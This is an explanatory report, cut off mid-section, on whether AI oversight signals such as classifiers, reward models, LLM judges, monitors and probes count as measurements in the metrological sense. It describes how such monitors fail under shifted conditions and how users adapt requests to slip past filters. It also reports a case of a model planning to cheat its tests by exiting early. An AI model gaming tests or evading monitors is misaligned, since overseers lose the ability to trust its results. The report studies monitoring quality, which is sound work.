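# When an AI Oversight Signal Counts as a Measurement Rather Than an Opinion

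## Oversight signals and the vocabulary of measurement

A widely used AI model produces far more text and actions than people can check by hand. The people responsible for it therefore use other software, much of it also AI, to flag harmful answers and identify actions that need a closer look. An oversight signal is any output of an automated system that people use to judge or steer an AI model's behaviour. It may be a number or a verdict such as "unsafe", and companies use both to decide whether to block a reply, change how they train a model, or hold back a release.

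Metrology, the science of measurement, has strict criteria for when a number counts as the result of a measurement. A reading from a laboratory thermometer can meet them, but it is much less clear whether a harmfulness score can. The answer may differ from one kind of oversight signal to another.

### Four kinds of oversight signal

A classifier sorts texts or records of actions into categories such as harmful and harmless. Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, and the operator picks the threshold above which an item counts as harmful. People or other models label a collection of example texts, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores fit the labels. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers that scan what users type and what the model writes, and block help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

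A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. Developers then use the reward model to train a second model, strengthening whatever tendencies earn high scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in the last training stage of its model R1, released in January 2025. It could check answers in mathematics and code by rule, but it relied on reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on open-ended requests, where no rule settles which answer is best.

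A large language model (LLM) can also grade or compare outputs without special training. A model prompted to do this is called an LLM judge. It receives the material and a set of instructions, for example a rubric from 1 to 10, and writes back a grade or a preference, often with reasons. A monitor is an LLM judge that reads another model's actions or reasoning as they happen and flags problems. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI described using GPT-4o to read the written reasoning of a second model while that model worked on programming tasks. The monitor flagged cases where the second model planned to cheat the tests, for instance by making a program exit before all the tests had run.

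While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each layer, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes in those numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described probes for detecting misuse of the company's Gemini models, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. They reported that their work had informed probes now running in publicly available versions of Gemini.

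### From a thermometer reading to a measurement result

Suppose a brewer lowers a platinum resistance thermometer into a tank to measure the water's temperature. The thermometer contains a coil of platinum wire whose electrical resistance rises as the wire gets warmer. Several steps lead from the coil's resistance to a trustworthy statement about the water, and each has a name in the corrected third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM 2012).

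The measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. "The temperature of the tank" is a poor description of one, since the water near the top may be a degree warmer than the water at the bottom. "The temperature at mid-depth at noon" is better. Any finite description leaves some details unspecified, which adds definitional uncertainty to the result. JCGM treats this uncertainty as a practical minimum that a better instrument cannot reduce, though a more detailed description of the measurand can change it. Measuring can also disturb the measurand. For example, a cold thermometer cools the water in a small glass, and someone then has to correct for that.

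The indication is the value the instrument itself provides. For the platinum coil, it is a resistance, say 107.79 ohms. An indication need not be the same kind of quantity as the measurand, which here is the temperature the brewer asked about. A digital thermometer does the conversion internally, so users can easily forget that it happens.

Converting ohms into degrees requires temperatures that are already known. A measurement standard realises the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty, for use as a reference. One of JCGM's examples for temperature is the triple-point-of-water cell, a sealed vessel in which ice, liquid water and vapour coexist at 0.01 °C. An organisation typically keeps a reference standard reserved for calibrating its other standards, and uses working standards for everyday checks on instruments.

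Calibration has two steps. First, a technician puts the thermometer into baths of known temperature and notes the resistance in each, with uncertainties for both the temperatures and the resistances. The coil might show 103.90 ohms at 10 °C and 111.67 ohms at 30 °C. Second, the technician uses these pairs to establish a relation that runs the other way, from an indication to a result. With such a relation in hand, 107.79 ohms means about 20.0 °C. JCGM remarks that people often take the first step for the whole of calibration. They also confuse calibration with adjustment, which means altering an instrument so that it shows prescribed values. Adjusting a thermometer presupposes a calibration and usually calls for a new one afterwards. And a bare curve from ohms to degrees does not yet deliver a measurement result, because it carries no information about uncertainty. (Machine learning has its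 own use of the word, to do with predicted probabilities; "probability calibration" keeps that sense apart.)

The temperature of the known baths was measured with a second thermometer. A calibration laboratory had compared that thermometer with its own reference, which a national institute had compared with its triple-point cells and other fixed points. A result is metrologically traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations like this one connects it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. Traceability is a property of the result, not of the instrument. Uncertainty necessarily grows along the chain from the reference to the brewery.

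Traceability makes measurement results comparable. Two results that trace back to the same unit can be compared even if, in JCGM's example, one is the distance from the Earth to the Moon and the other the distance from Paris to London. A traceable result can still be too uncertain for its intended use, and a technician somewhere along the chain can still have made a mistake.

An influence quantity does not affect the measured quantity but changes the relation between the indication and the result. Long connecting wires have their own resistance, which a simple circuit adds to the coil's. An extra 0.2 ohms makes the water seem half a degree warmer than it is. If the wires warm up, the reading also drifts.

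Measurement uncertainty, finally, is a non-negative number that describes how widely the values that one attributes to the measurand spread, given the information used. Say that repeated readings in the tank scatter with a standard deviation of 0.03 °C, that the calibration certificate contributes 0.04 °C, and that imperfect knowledge of the wires contributes 0.12 °C. Metrologists evaluate the first figure by statistics on repeated readings (a Type A evaluation) and the other two from certificates, specifications or experience (Type B). Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, gives the usual rule for combining independent contributions, which is to take the square root of the sum of their squares:

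u = √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0.12²) = 0.13 °C

Engineers commonly double this figure to get an interval that covers about 95% of the probability, assuming a roughly normal distribution. The brewer would then report 20.0 °C ± 0.26 °C.

If the brewer averages thousands of readings, the 0.03 nearly disappears, but the total falls only from 0.13 to about 0.126 because the wires bias every reading in the same direction. Piano explains that averaging reduces random errors but not systematic ones, which often stay hidden until someone compares the instrument with a reference.

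Uncertainty is also distinct from error, which is the difference between the measured value and the true one. The brewer cannot know the error without knowing the true temperature. In the older approach to measurement, the aim was to get as close as possible to a single true value. In the other approach that JCGM describes, the aim is to find an interval of reasonable values justified by the information from the measurement. More information may narrow that interval but never reduces it to a single value.

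JCGM defines measurement as obtaining, by experiment, one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. The notes to the definition add that measurement presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use, a set procedure, and a calibrated system that follows that procedure. JCGM excludes nominal properties, whose values are categories without size or order, such as a country code or a blood group, and calls determining one of them an examination.

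### Who keeps the vocabulary

Seven international organisations founded the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology in 1997, and an eighth joined in 2005. Its members include the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), the standards bodies ISO and IEC, the international unions for chemistry and physics, and bodies for legal metrology, clinical chemistry and laboratory accreditation. One working group maintains the vocabulary, and another maintains its companion, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which contains the rules for calculations like the brewer's.

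The second edition of the vocabulary dates from 1993. The third, from 2008, was the first to cover measurement in chemistry and laboratory medicine. Work on a fourth has been slow. A committee draft went to the member organisations in 2021 and drew over 1,500 comments, by JCGM's count. A second draft, in 2023, drew more than 750, according to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

Much of the remaining trouble concerned the definition of "uncertainty". The two working groups agreed on ten related entries but not on that one. A proposal would have defined uncertainty as the doubt that remains about a measurand's value after the measurement, instead of as a number that expresses a spread. About 900 people attended a webinar on the proposal in July 2025. About 450 gave an opinion and two thirds of them were in favour, but half also said they needed more justification before they could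 form a view. The vocabulary group kept the old definition. Specialists have therefore not settled whether uncertainty is a state of knowledge or a parameter that describes one, though they agree on most of what to do about it.

At the January meeting, the committee decided to put the text to a vote and accept only editorial comments. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, ran from 21 April to 14 July 2026. In June, ISO's catalogue still listed as current ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2007), its equivalent of the third edition. A ballot draft can still change, so the third edition is the one to cite unless the committee has published its successor.

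### Why it matters which signals are measurements

A brewer's temperature reading of "20.0 °C" and a classifier's output of "harmful: 0.93" look much alike on a screen. The temperature reading is backed by a chain of comparisons that anyone can ask to see. The 0.93 comes from a classifier trained on examples that people or models labelled under somebody's instructions.

When a colleague calls a reply harmful, people naturally ask what she means by harmful and whether others would agree. They seldom ask these questions about a score in a log, because the judging happened earlier and elsewhere, and the score is recorded without saying who the judges were or what instructions they had.

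A classifier that reproduces careful human judgment at scale is still useful. The harm comes from treating its judgment as a measurement, like a temperature in degrees. A team that treats a score of 0.93 this way will rely on it for languages or types of request on which nobody has checked the classifier. It will compare the score with another company's 0.93, though the two share no reference. It may also average many scores and mistake the stability of the average for accuracy.

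The usual vocabulary of AI evaluation makes it easy to mistake an opinion for a measurement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public catalogue of AI metrics and measurement methods. Under "measurement method" it lists a reading-comprehension benchmark, a series of reasoning puzzles, and tests of whether a system misuses the tools connected to it. One of the metrics is the compliance rate, the percentage of prompts with which a model complies. Counting is a legitimate form of measurement, but someone or something must first decide what qualifies as complying in each case. NIST states that a listing implies no endorsement or validation. Governments have also adopted the language of measurement. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that a group of them met in San Diego and confirmed a new name and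 mandate centred on measuring and evaluating advanced AI.

Metrologists have begun to look at AI. The working group on measurement uncertainty held a workshop on the subject during its meeting of 17–21 November 2025 (BIPM, 2025) to find out what the group could contribute. Experts from national metrology institutes gave four presentations, and a round-table discussion followed. The January minutes of JCGM record three takeaways: the AI and metrology communities need a shared AI terminology, metrological principles have value for assuring the quality of AI data and results, and uncertainty is relevant to AI classification and examination tasks.

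None of these starting points gives the operator of a monitor a method for calibrating it. A further workshop at BIPM on 11 March 2026 was closer to practice. Its agenda, BIPM's *AI in a metrological context* (2026), listed talks on certifying safety-relevant AI applications and on metrics and data for testing AI systems.

The takeaway about classification matters most for oversight signals, because a classifier's final output is usually a category. Under the third edition, assigning a category is not measurement, however good the classifier. The ballot draft covers such categorical properties in a separate chapter.

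## What separates a measurement from an opinion

Under JCGM's definition, a measurement must produce values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity, but the definition doesn't specify what makes an attribution reasonable. An experienced moderator who reads a reply and rates its harm at 7 out of 10 also thinks her number is reasonable, so the definition alone doesn't explain why a measurement would deserve more trust than her rating.

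Luca Mari is a professor of measurement science and belongs to the working group behind the vocabulary. In the 2017 paper *A structural interpretation of measurement and some related epistemological issues*, Mari, Carbone and colleagues attributed trust in measurement to the structure of the process that produces the result. If the process has the right structure, its result depends on the thing measured, which the paper calls object-relatedness or objectivity. The result also means the same to everyone, and other people can reproduce it, which the paper calls subject-independence or intersubjectivity.

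### Depending on the object, and on nobody in particular

More exactly, in an object-related process, the instrument interacts with the object through the property in question, or through another property that laws connect with it. The result must depend only on that property when the surrounding conditions are held constant. A result is subject-independent if replacing the people involved would not change it. An earlier paper by Mari, *A quest for the definition of measurement*, describes subject-independence as the requirement that users in different places and at different times be able to interpret the result in the same way.

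A signal can have either feature without the other. The moderator's rating may track harm closely, but if she keeps her scale in her head, nobody else knows what her 7 means. Conversely, everyone who counts the swear words in a reply gets the same number and understands it, but that number has little to do with harm.

A good physical instrument has both features, and Mari and colleagues use a pair of equations to show how. Let Y be the measurand, X the indication and Z everything else that affects the indication. The instrument turns Y into X, and the person using it has to work backwards:

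X = f\*(Y, Z), and therefore Y = f(X, Z)

For the brewer's platinum coil, X is a resistance in ohms, Y is the temperature in degrees Celsius and Z is the resistance of the connecting wires. Near room temperature, X is roughly 100 + 0.39Y + Z, so Y is (X − 100 − Z)/0.39. Leaving out a Z of 0.2 ohms produces the brewer's half-degree error. Calibration provides the 100 and the 0.39, which let someone unfamiliar with the coil read the result in degrees. Physics gives us reason to believe that temperature changes the resistance, and it shows that Z belongs in the equation.

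For an LLM judge, X is the score it prints, and Z would include the wording of the instructions and perhaps the length of the reply. But nobody can write down f\*, and people often leave Y, the harm itself, undefined.

### Weighing stars and scoring researchers

Mari and colleagues try their account on a case from astronomy and a case from university administration. The astronomical task is to find the mass of a star. A lone star's mass is out of reach, but when two stars orbit each other, their motion depends on their masses. If r is the distance between them, T the time they take to complete an orbit and G the gravitational constant, their total mass is

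M = 4π²r³ / (GT²)

The heavier star lies closer to the pair's common centre of mass. If the stars are at distances r_A and r_B from that centre, star A has mass M × r_B / r, where M is the pair's total mass and r is the distance between the stars. When mass is measured in Suns, distance in Earth–Sun distances and time in years, M = r³/T², where T is the time the stars take to complete an orbit. If the stars are 20 units apart and take 50 years to complete an orbit, their total mass is 8,000/2,500 = 3.2 times the Sun's. If A is 5 units from the centre and B is 15, A has 2.4 times the Sun's mass and B has 0.8.

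Astronomers measure the distance between the stars indirectly. They use a telescope with a micrometer to record the angle between the stars over many years, fit an ellipse to the positions, and work out how far the orbit tilts away from the line of sight. They check the fit against Kepler's law that an orbiting body sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Multiplying the angle, corrected for the tilt, by the stars' distance from the Earth gives r. Because the formula cubes r, a 2% uncertainty in the distance from the Earth becomes about 6% in the mass. An astronomer can therefore state how far to trust the 3.2 and which step contributes most of the uncertainty.

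The administrative task is to score researchers by journal impact factor. A journal's impact factor for 2015 is the average number of citations that its articles from 2013 and 2014 received in 2015. Each article gets the impact factor of its journal, and a researcher's score is the average over their articles. The number of articles only breaks ties, so someone with one article in a journal of impact factor 5 outranks someone with thirty articles that average 4.9.

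At first, this procedure seems as good as the astronomers'. It starts from the researcher's publications, and anyone can look up the factors and repeat the sum. Mari and colleagues find the same stages in both cases. People set a task, adopt a general model connecting the property to things they can observe, fit that model to the object, choose instruments and calculations, and carry out the work.

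The cases differ in the reasons for believing each stage. Astronomers accept the laws that connect mass with motion because those laws have succeeded on other problems, and they can check the answer by other methods, such as analysing the stars' light. No comparable body of laws connects research performance with anything else. Astronomers can also refine their model, for instance by no longer treating the stars as points, and the refined versions remain compatible. Counting books as well as articles may drastically change a ranking of researchers, and nothing in the procedure shows which ranking is better. Rival scoring methods in use also contradict each other strongly.

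Mari and colleagues cautiously conclude that the impact-factor procedure has the right structure to be a candidate for measurement but may lack the justification. This is hard to reconcile with their thesis that structure is what distinguishes measurement. If the impact-factor procedure has the same structure as a measurement procedure, the difference must come from the reasons for believing each step. "Structure" then has to include the justification for the steps as well as their sequence.

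A typical LLM judge is more like a journal's impact factor than a telescope. Another team using the same model and prompt can reproduce its scores, at least roughly. But rewriting the rubric may change the ranking, and there are no established laws relating harmfulness to other quantities that we could use to check which rubric was right.

### Three easier accounts, tried on "harm: 7/10"

Mari and colleagues reach their view by rejecting three simpler ones, which they call stereotypes. Each would be convenient for someone who wants to count an LLM judge's rating of a reply, such as "harm: 7/10", as a measurement.

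Before the judge can measure the reply's harmfulness, someone has to decide whether harm means what an average reader could do with the reply or what the most dangerous reader could do, and whether to subtract what that reader could find in a library. These choices help define the measurand, and they leave some definitional uncertainty. Naive realism accounts for neither the choices nor the uncertainty. It holds that quantities have true values in the world, which a perfect instrument would display exactly and real instruments display with some error. On this view, the reply has a true harmfulness, perhaps 6.4, which the judge has overestimated by 0.6, but it is unclear what the 6.4 refers to until someone has defined harm.

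More careful forms of realism survive this criticism. Eran Tal's *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the realist idea of accuracy as closeness to a true value, which people can only estimate. Realists can then easily explain why scientists try to reduce error and why different methods often agree. Operationalists find this much harder to explain because they define a quantity by the procedure used to measure it.

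An operationalist would count the judge's score as a measurement, because the model version and the prompt specify an operation that yields a number. On this view, the judge can never be wrong. If a second judge gives the same reply a 4, the two do not disagree, because each has measured a different quantity, harm according to its own model and prompt. But nobody who acts on the score understands it that way. A team blocks the reply because of what people might do with it. Mari and colleagues make the general point that people report results and use them far from the setting that produced them. What people intend to measure therefore usually differs from what the instrument interacted with.

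The remaining account treats measurement as representation, which means assigning numbers so that relations among the numbers mirror relations among the things. The psychologist S. S. Stevens held the most permissive version, accepting any rule for assigning numerals. If the judge ranks replies consistently, so that A above B and B above C implies A above C, its scores represent that ranking faithfully. But a ranking of the replies by length would pass the same test. Mari and colleagues regard such consistency as a precondition for measuring, and they regard the theory that studies it as a theory of how to build scales. That theory leaves out the step in which somebody applies an instrument to a thing.

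Attaching a number to a judgement does little to make it a measurement. Someone who glances at a table and says from experience that it is 1.2 metres long has given a number with a proper unit, and Mari points out that a purely mathematical account would have to accept this as a measurement result. *Quantities, Quantification, and the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Measurement* (Mari, Maul and colleagues, 2016) argues that quantification is neither sufficient nor necessary for measurement. "Harm: 7/10" is therefore no closer to being a measurement than "rather harmful". The claim that quantification is unnecessary would help classifiers, because it allows assigning a category to count as measurement if the process is good enough. JCGM's third edition does not go that far and keeps a separate word, "examination", for determining a category.

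### Bad measurements and black boxes

According to Mari and colleagues, all three rejected accounts assume that measurement can be understood as a black box, from its inputs and outputs alone. In the lecture *What is measurement and what might it become?*, Mari (2025) argues that a bad measurement is not a contradiction but a black-box measurement is, because measurement owes its prestige to a public and transparent statement of how reliable the result is.

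For example, a cheap kitchen scale might weigh flour to within 50 grams, and its maker can document that error and explain its source. An old cook who weighs flour in her hand might never be more than 5 grams off. Anyone baking a cake today should prefer the cook's estimate, even though it is an opinion and the scale's reading is a measurement. But a stranger who finds only her number on a slip of paper has no grounds for relying on it, and she may be unable to explain which of her estimates to doubt.

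Accuracy alone does not turn an opinion into a measurement. An LLM judge might agree with a panel of experts more often than the experts agree among themselves, but its scores are still opinions if nobody can explain how it produces them and how far to trust them.

Mari's contradiction about black boxes arises when nobody can explain how the instrument works, not merely when its user can't. Most people who use a digital thermometer have no idea how it works, but this does no harm because the maker and the calibration laboratory do know and can show their documents. Mari does not specify how deep into a neural network such an explanation would have to reach.

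### The case for trusting the box anyway

A practical person may argue that a classifier's accuracy on a representative sample is all anyone needs to know. Suppose an operator draws 2,000 conversations at random from last month's traffic and has careful people label them. The classifier agrees with the labels in 1,900 cases, or 95%, with a sampling margin of about one percentage point either way. The operator can calculate that margin without knowing how the classifier works internally, and can publish it with the figure and the sampling method.

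This objection is stronger than it looks because it rests on Mari and colleagues' own standard, that measurement is dependable because "we know how much we can rely on it". The operator appears to know that. They also concede that naive black-box models may be acceptable in practice when the required quality is much lower than the methods can deliver.

The best reply is that structure justifies trust outside the sample. A test like the operator's averages over the conditions that occurred last month (Z in the equation above) without showing how X depends on them. Suppose 150 of the 2,000 conversations were in Tagalog and all 100 errors fell among them. The classifier was then perfect in every other language and wrong two times out of three in Tagalog. If the share of Tagalog doubles next month, accuracy drops from 95% to 90%, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The operator could break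 down the results by language, but only if they think to check it. With a model of the process, they would know which changes matter. The brewer can correct for longer wires in a brewery that nobody has tested, because she knows how wires affect the reading.

Metrologists also predict what an instrument would show under conditions that nobody can produce. They define the second by a caesium atom free from every disturbance, which no laboratory has. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes how they vary the density of the atoms in an atomic clock and use theory and statistics to predict the frequency the clock would show at zero density. A random sample of running clocks could not supply this figure. Metrologists include the uncertainty of the prediction in the clock's overall uncertainty.

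A signal can also be "right 95% of the time" and still be unsafe to act on. Tal retells a case from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana was on a team using machine learning to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. Given one patient who had died and one who had survived, his neural network ranked their risk correctly 86% of the time. Another algorithm, trained on the same data, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors realised this was probably because they often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved lives. The network had picked up the same pattern and rated asthmatics as low-risk, so a hospital that followed it would have withdrawn the care that kept their risk low.

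Tal sees no sign that the team miscounted deaths, and a more representative sample would not have helped. The doctors wanted to know how likely each patient was to die if everyone received the same treatment, but the records showed who had died under the treatment actually given. To collect the labels the doctors needed, a hospital would have had to withhold special care from asthmatics. A monitor could acquire the same fault from its training data if reviewers had stopped the most dangerous-looking conversations before they caused harm.

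Scoring a model by its agreement with labels reflects what Tal calls the "label-matching" conception of accuracy. In metrology, accuracy means closeness to the measurand, the quantity being measured, as defined. A clock built only to match a reference clock would inherit its faults, so metrologists account for the reference clock's known biases and uncertainties when they evaluate the new one.

### Where the reply is weak

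Physical instruments also have limits outside the conditions in which they were tested. A thermometer's calibration certificate, for example, does not cover its use in a furnace. Phillips, Estler and colleagues make the conditions under which a calibration is valid a main topic of their account. People can often predict how a well-understood instrument will behave somewhat beyond its tested range, and can recognise when they have left that range. This advantage over a classifier is a matter of degree, and a developer who tests a classifier under many deliberately varied conditions can gain part of it without examining the classifier's internal workings.

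Another problem is that trust in the structure itself rests on a track record, though a longer and more varied one. Mari and colleagues explain that scientists accept the laws used to weigh stars because those laws succeeded in many independent circumstances. A defender of the black box can answer that a classifier with a good record across enough independent circumstances should earn the same trust, and in principle that seems right. In practice, companies replace their models every few months, which leaves less time to build a record than there is for a law of gravity, which stays the same.

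Ohnesorge (2023), in *The Epistemic Privilege of Measurement*, attacks the structural account from history. Between the 1680s and the 1720s, several scientists tried to establish how far the Earth departs from a perfect sphere. Newton derived a flattening at the poles of 1/230 from his theory of universal gravitation. Christiaan Huygens thought it absurd that all particles of matter should attract each other, and his own theory gave 1/578. Giovanni Domenico Cassini and his son Jacques distrusted both theories. They surveyed two neighbouring stretches of a meridian and concluded that the Earth was elongated towards the poles, by 1/95. (The modern figure is a flattening of about 1/298.)

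The structural account seems to require a shared general theory of the quantity. These men had none, but they still treated their conflicting numbers as errors that needed explaining. Huygens argued that earlier experimenters had let their pendulums swing too widely. Newton corrected a French pendulum result for the expansion of the instrument in tropical heat. John Desaguliers, an ally of Newton's, showed that the Cassinis' surveying errors could exceed the difference they had found, which was 97 toises (an old French unit of nearly two metres) in about 57,000. Ohnesorge concludes that measurement begins with two commitments: that the same conditions should give the same result, and that any variation should either follow a law or come from a disturbance one can look for.

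The example weakens the demand for an established theory, which gives some support to people who hope to measure harmfulness without a theory of harm. It gives less support to black-box measurement, because Newton and Huygens could each examine the other side's procedure and point to a pendulum's swing or the heat of the air. When two classifiers disagree about a reply, their developers often have nothing comparable to point to, and they usually ask a person which classifier is right.

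The objector is therefore partly right. A tested black box is sensible to use as long as conditions stay like those in the sample and the labels record what the operator cares about. It works as a judgment with a known record. In oversight, however, conditions often don't stay like those in the sample, because the supervised models change and some users adapt their requests to get past the filter.

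### Coherence without standards, and attributes nobody can see

Tal's account of measurement, which philosophers call model-based, is close to Mari's. In this account, measurement has two levels. The first is a concrete process in which an instrument interacts with an object and its surroundings. The second is a model of that process, which people use to infer a result from the instrument's indication. A good result has to fit the background theory about the quantity and agree with results from other instruments, environments and models of the process.

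Mari and colleagues want results that trace back to measurement standards through chains of calibration. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, argues that calibration is the activity of building and testing models of a measurement process, and that standards are useful for it but not necessary. On his account, the models must predict well and cohere with each other. If he is right, harmfulness could be measurable even though it has no equivalent of the triple-point cell. A team could instead compare several signals that work on different principles and try to explain every disagreement between them.

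However, agreement is weaker evidence if the signals have a common source. Two judges built on similar training data could easily share a bias, and averaging their scores would not remove it, just as averaging did not remove the effect of the brewer's wires. Tal also notes that a machine-learning model, unlike a model used in measurement, represents the data and not the measurement process. This difference counts against the black box even on his more liberal view.

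Psychologists have faced a similar situation for a century, because nobody can observe intelligence or reading ability directly. They treat such an attribute as latent, meaning that one has to infer it from behaviour, and build statistical models of how it affects answers to test questions. In one of the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability P that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

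ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly, and someone one unit above it has about a 73% chance. Psychometricians calibrate a questionnaire by checking that real answers fit this pattern and assigning each question a difficulty. A safety team could try the same with replies in place of people and yes/no rubric questions in place of test questions.

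A good fit would still not show that the scale measures harm. Establishing what a test measures is called validation, and psychometricians often do it by checking whether different tests of the supposed attribute agree. The psychologist Denny Borsboom, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets a stricter requirement, that the attribute must exist and variations in it must cause variations in the test's outcomes. This is very close to object-relatedness. Others doubt that the field meets its own standards. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova complains that researchers who study well-being often avoid theorising about it, which reduces validation to a technical exercise. Joel Michell argues that psychometricians have never seriously tested whether their attributes are quantities at all. Borsboom and a colleague answer that a model like Rasch's can fail to fit real data, and so provides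 an indirect test.

Robert Mislevy, who works in educational measurement, warns in his foreword to *Measurement Across the Sciences* by Mari, Wilson and Maul (2023) against using a weak definition to justify calling numbers measurements and then assuming a strong one, without saying so, when interpreting them. An AI team can make this mistake just as easily if it calls a judge's score a measurement because a fixed rule produced it, and then treats a fall from 7 to 6 like a fall in temperature.

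### Five conditions

These accounts overlap enough to yield a working test. A signal counts as a measurement if it meets five conditions:

1. **A defined measurand.** Someone has described the property in enough detail for the intended use.
2. **Calibration.** Someone has calibrated the signal against known reference values.
3. **Traceability.** The chain of calibrations reaches a reference that other people share.
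4. **Stated uncertainty.** The result comes with its measurement uncertainty.
5. **A justified link from property to signal.** There are reasons, beyond agreement with past labels, to believe that the property drives the indication and that other influences are either small or corrected for.

This report combines these five conditions from several sources, none of which lists them all. The first four come from JCGM's vocabulary. JCGM's definition of measurement requires neither traceability nor a stated uncertainty, so this test is stricter. The fifth combines object-relatedness with Borsboom's causal requirement and Tal's requirement for a model of the process. Tal would presumably drop the third condition, or accept coherence among methods in its place. Ohnesorge's history suggests reading the fifth generously, so that a link can be good enough to use before anyone has a theory of it.

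It is less clear whether the conditions are a matter of degree, and Mari's own position seems to have shifted. In *A quest for the definition of measurement*, he required enough objectivity and intersubjectivity for the intended use, so a process that fell short would not be measurement at all. A decade later, Mari and colleagues call such a process a bad measurement, as long as it meets some basic conditions. The later view fits his remark about bad measurement better, and it suggests that a process must meet a minimum to count as measurement but can be better or worse above that minimum.

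Three of the five conditions are matters of degree. A definition can be more or less detailed, a calibration can cover a narrow or wide range of circumstances, and the reasons for believing in a link can be weak or strong. How much is enough depends on the use. A score that sorts conversations for human review needs less than one used to decide a release. Traceability and stated uncertainty are closer to all or nothing. One missing calibration breaks the chain, however good the others are, and a result either comes with an uncertainty or does not. A large uncertainty still meets the condition. A harm score of 7 ± 3 that met the other four conditions would be a poor measurement, useless for many purposes, but its users would know that before they relied on it.

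## Defining what a classifier is supposed to detect

The first of the five conditions is a defined measurand, which the word "harmful" does not supply. For example, a user might ask a chatbot how to build a bomb and get a confident, tidy recipe with one wrong ingredient. The device would never go off, but the mixture would fill the user's kitchen with poisonous fumes.

Whether this reply counts as harmful depends on who is asking. An engineer who wants to know if the model still refuses such requests will say yes, because the model tried to comply. A security officer who worries about working recipes will say no. A doctor thinking of the fumes will say yes, but not for the engineer's reason. Other replies combine these properties differently:

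| Reply | Model tried to comply with a dangerous request | Instructions would work | A reader would be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb recipe with a wrong ingredient that gives off fumes | yes | no | yes |
| Correct recipe that needs a material the user cannot get | yes | yes | no |
| Refusal that explains too exactly why the recipe is dangerous, to a user who then follows it | no | yes | yes |
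| Wrong dose of medicine, given to a patient who asked in good faith | no | no | yes |

None of these properties implies another, so a classifier can detect one accurately and be useless for the others. Suppose a company collects 1,000 replies to requests for weapons. The model tried to comply in 400 of them, and 120 of those contain instructions that would work. None of the refusals do. A flawless classifier for attempted compliance flags 400 replies, while one for working instructions flags 120. They disagree on 280 replies, or 28%, even though both are correct. Someone who knows them only as "harmfulness classifiers" would conclude that at least one is poor.

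### Why more labels do not help

An incomplete description of the measurand leaves definitional uncertainty. For the brewer, this was the difference of about one degree between the top and bottom of the tank. For this company it is much larger, because 40% of replies are "harmful" on the engineer's interpretation and 12% on the security officer's.

The company might try to settle the matter by paying for more labels. Suppose 60% of its reviewers take "harmful" to mean attempted compliance and 40% take it to mean working instructions. As the labels accumulate, the share marked harmful settles at

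0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 12% = 28.8%

The standard error of the 28.8% figure is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 labels and about 0.14 with 100,000. The larger sample makes the estimate very precise, but 28.8% is not the frequency of either property. It reflects the mix of reviewers and would change if the company hired different ones. More labels reduce the sampling error but not the gap between 12% and 40%, which only a more detailed definition can narrow.

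No definition removes all ambiguity. If a classifier is supposed to detect instructions that "would work", the definition still leaves open who would be following them, since a chemist would notice a wrong ingredient and replace it. Whoever writes the definition can stop refining it once the remaining readings would all lead to the same decision.

Some disagreements between LLM judges also seem to come from an undefined standard. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) gave 21 judges 50,013 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better overall. It also asked them to compare the responses on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and correctness. Among the 19 judges whose attribute verdicts didn't depend heavily on presentation order, those that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They mostly identified the same differences but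 weighted them differently. Choosing the weights is part of defining "better", and the judges had been given no weights to use. Fitting the weights to a chosen set of reference labels, without changing the models, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

Cao and colleagues found that judges who disagreed about the winner agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, compared with 64.2% for factual accuracy. This seems to count against the bomb-recipe example, but a judge can say which of two responses is more harmful without deciding where harm begins, which a classifier has to do. The researchers also counted a comparison only if each judge gave the same definite answer in both orders of presentation, which probably removed many of the doubtful cases.

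### When several ratings are defensible

A careful reviewer might find both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable labels for a faulty bomb recipe. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. Evaluators usually validate an LLM judge by collecting several human ratings of each item, reducing them to a single "gold" label, often by majority vote, and counting how often the judge matches it. This method treats every minority rating as a mistake, even when more than one rating is reasonable.

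The problem starts with the rating form, which may force the rater to pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced-choice form with one that asks for a response set, meaning every option the rater finds reasonable. A yes/no question has two options but three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both.

Their model of a rating begins with the response sets that raters would endorse on careful reading. Careless slips change some of these sets, and the forced choice then reduces each set to a single option. In symbols,

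O = F(Eθ)

where θ is the share of raters holding each response set, E contains the probabilities of slips, F contains the probabilities of picking each option from a set, and O is the share of raters who end up choosing each option.

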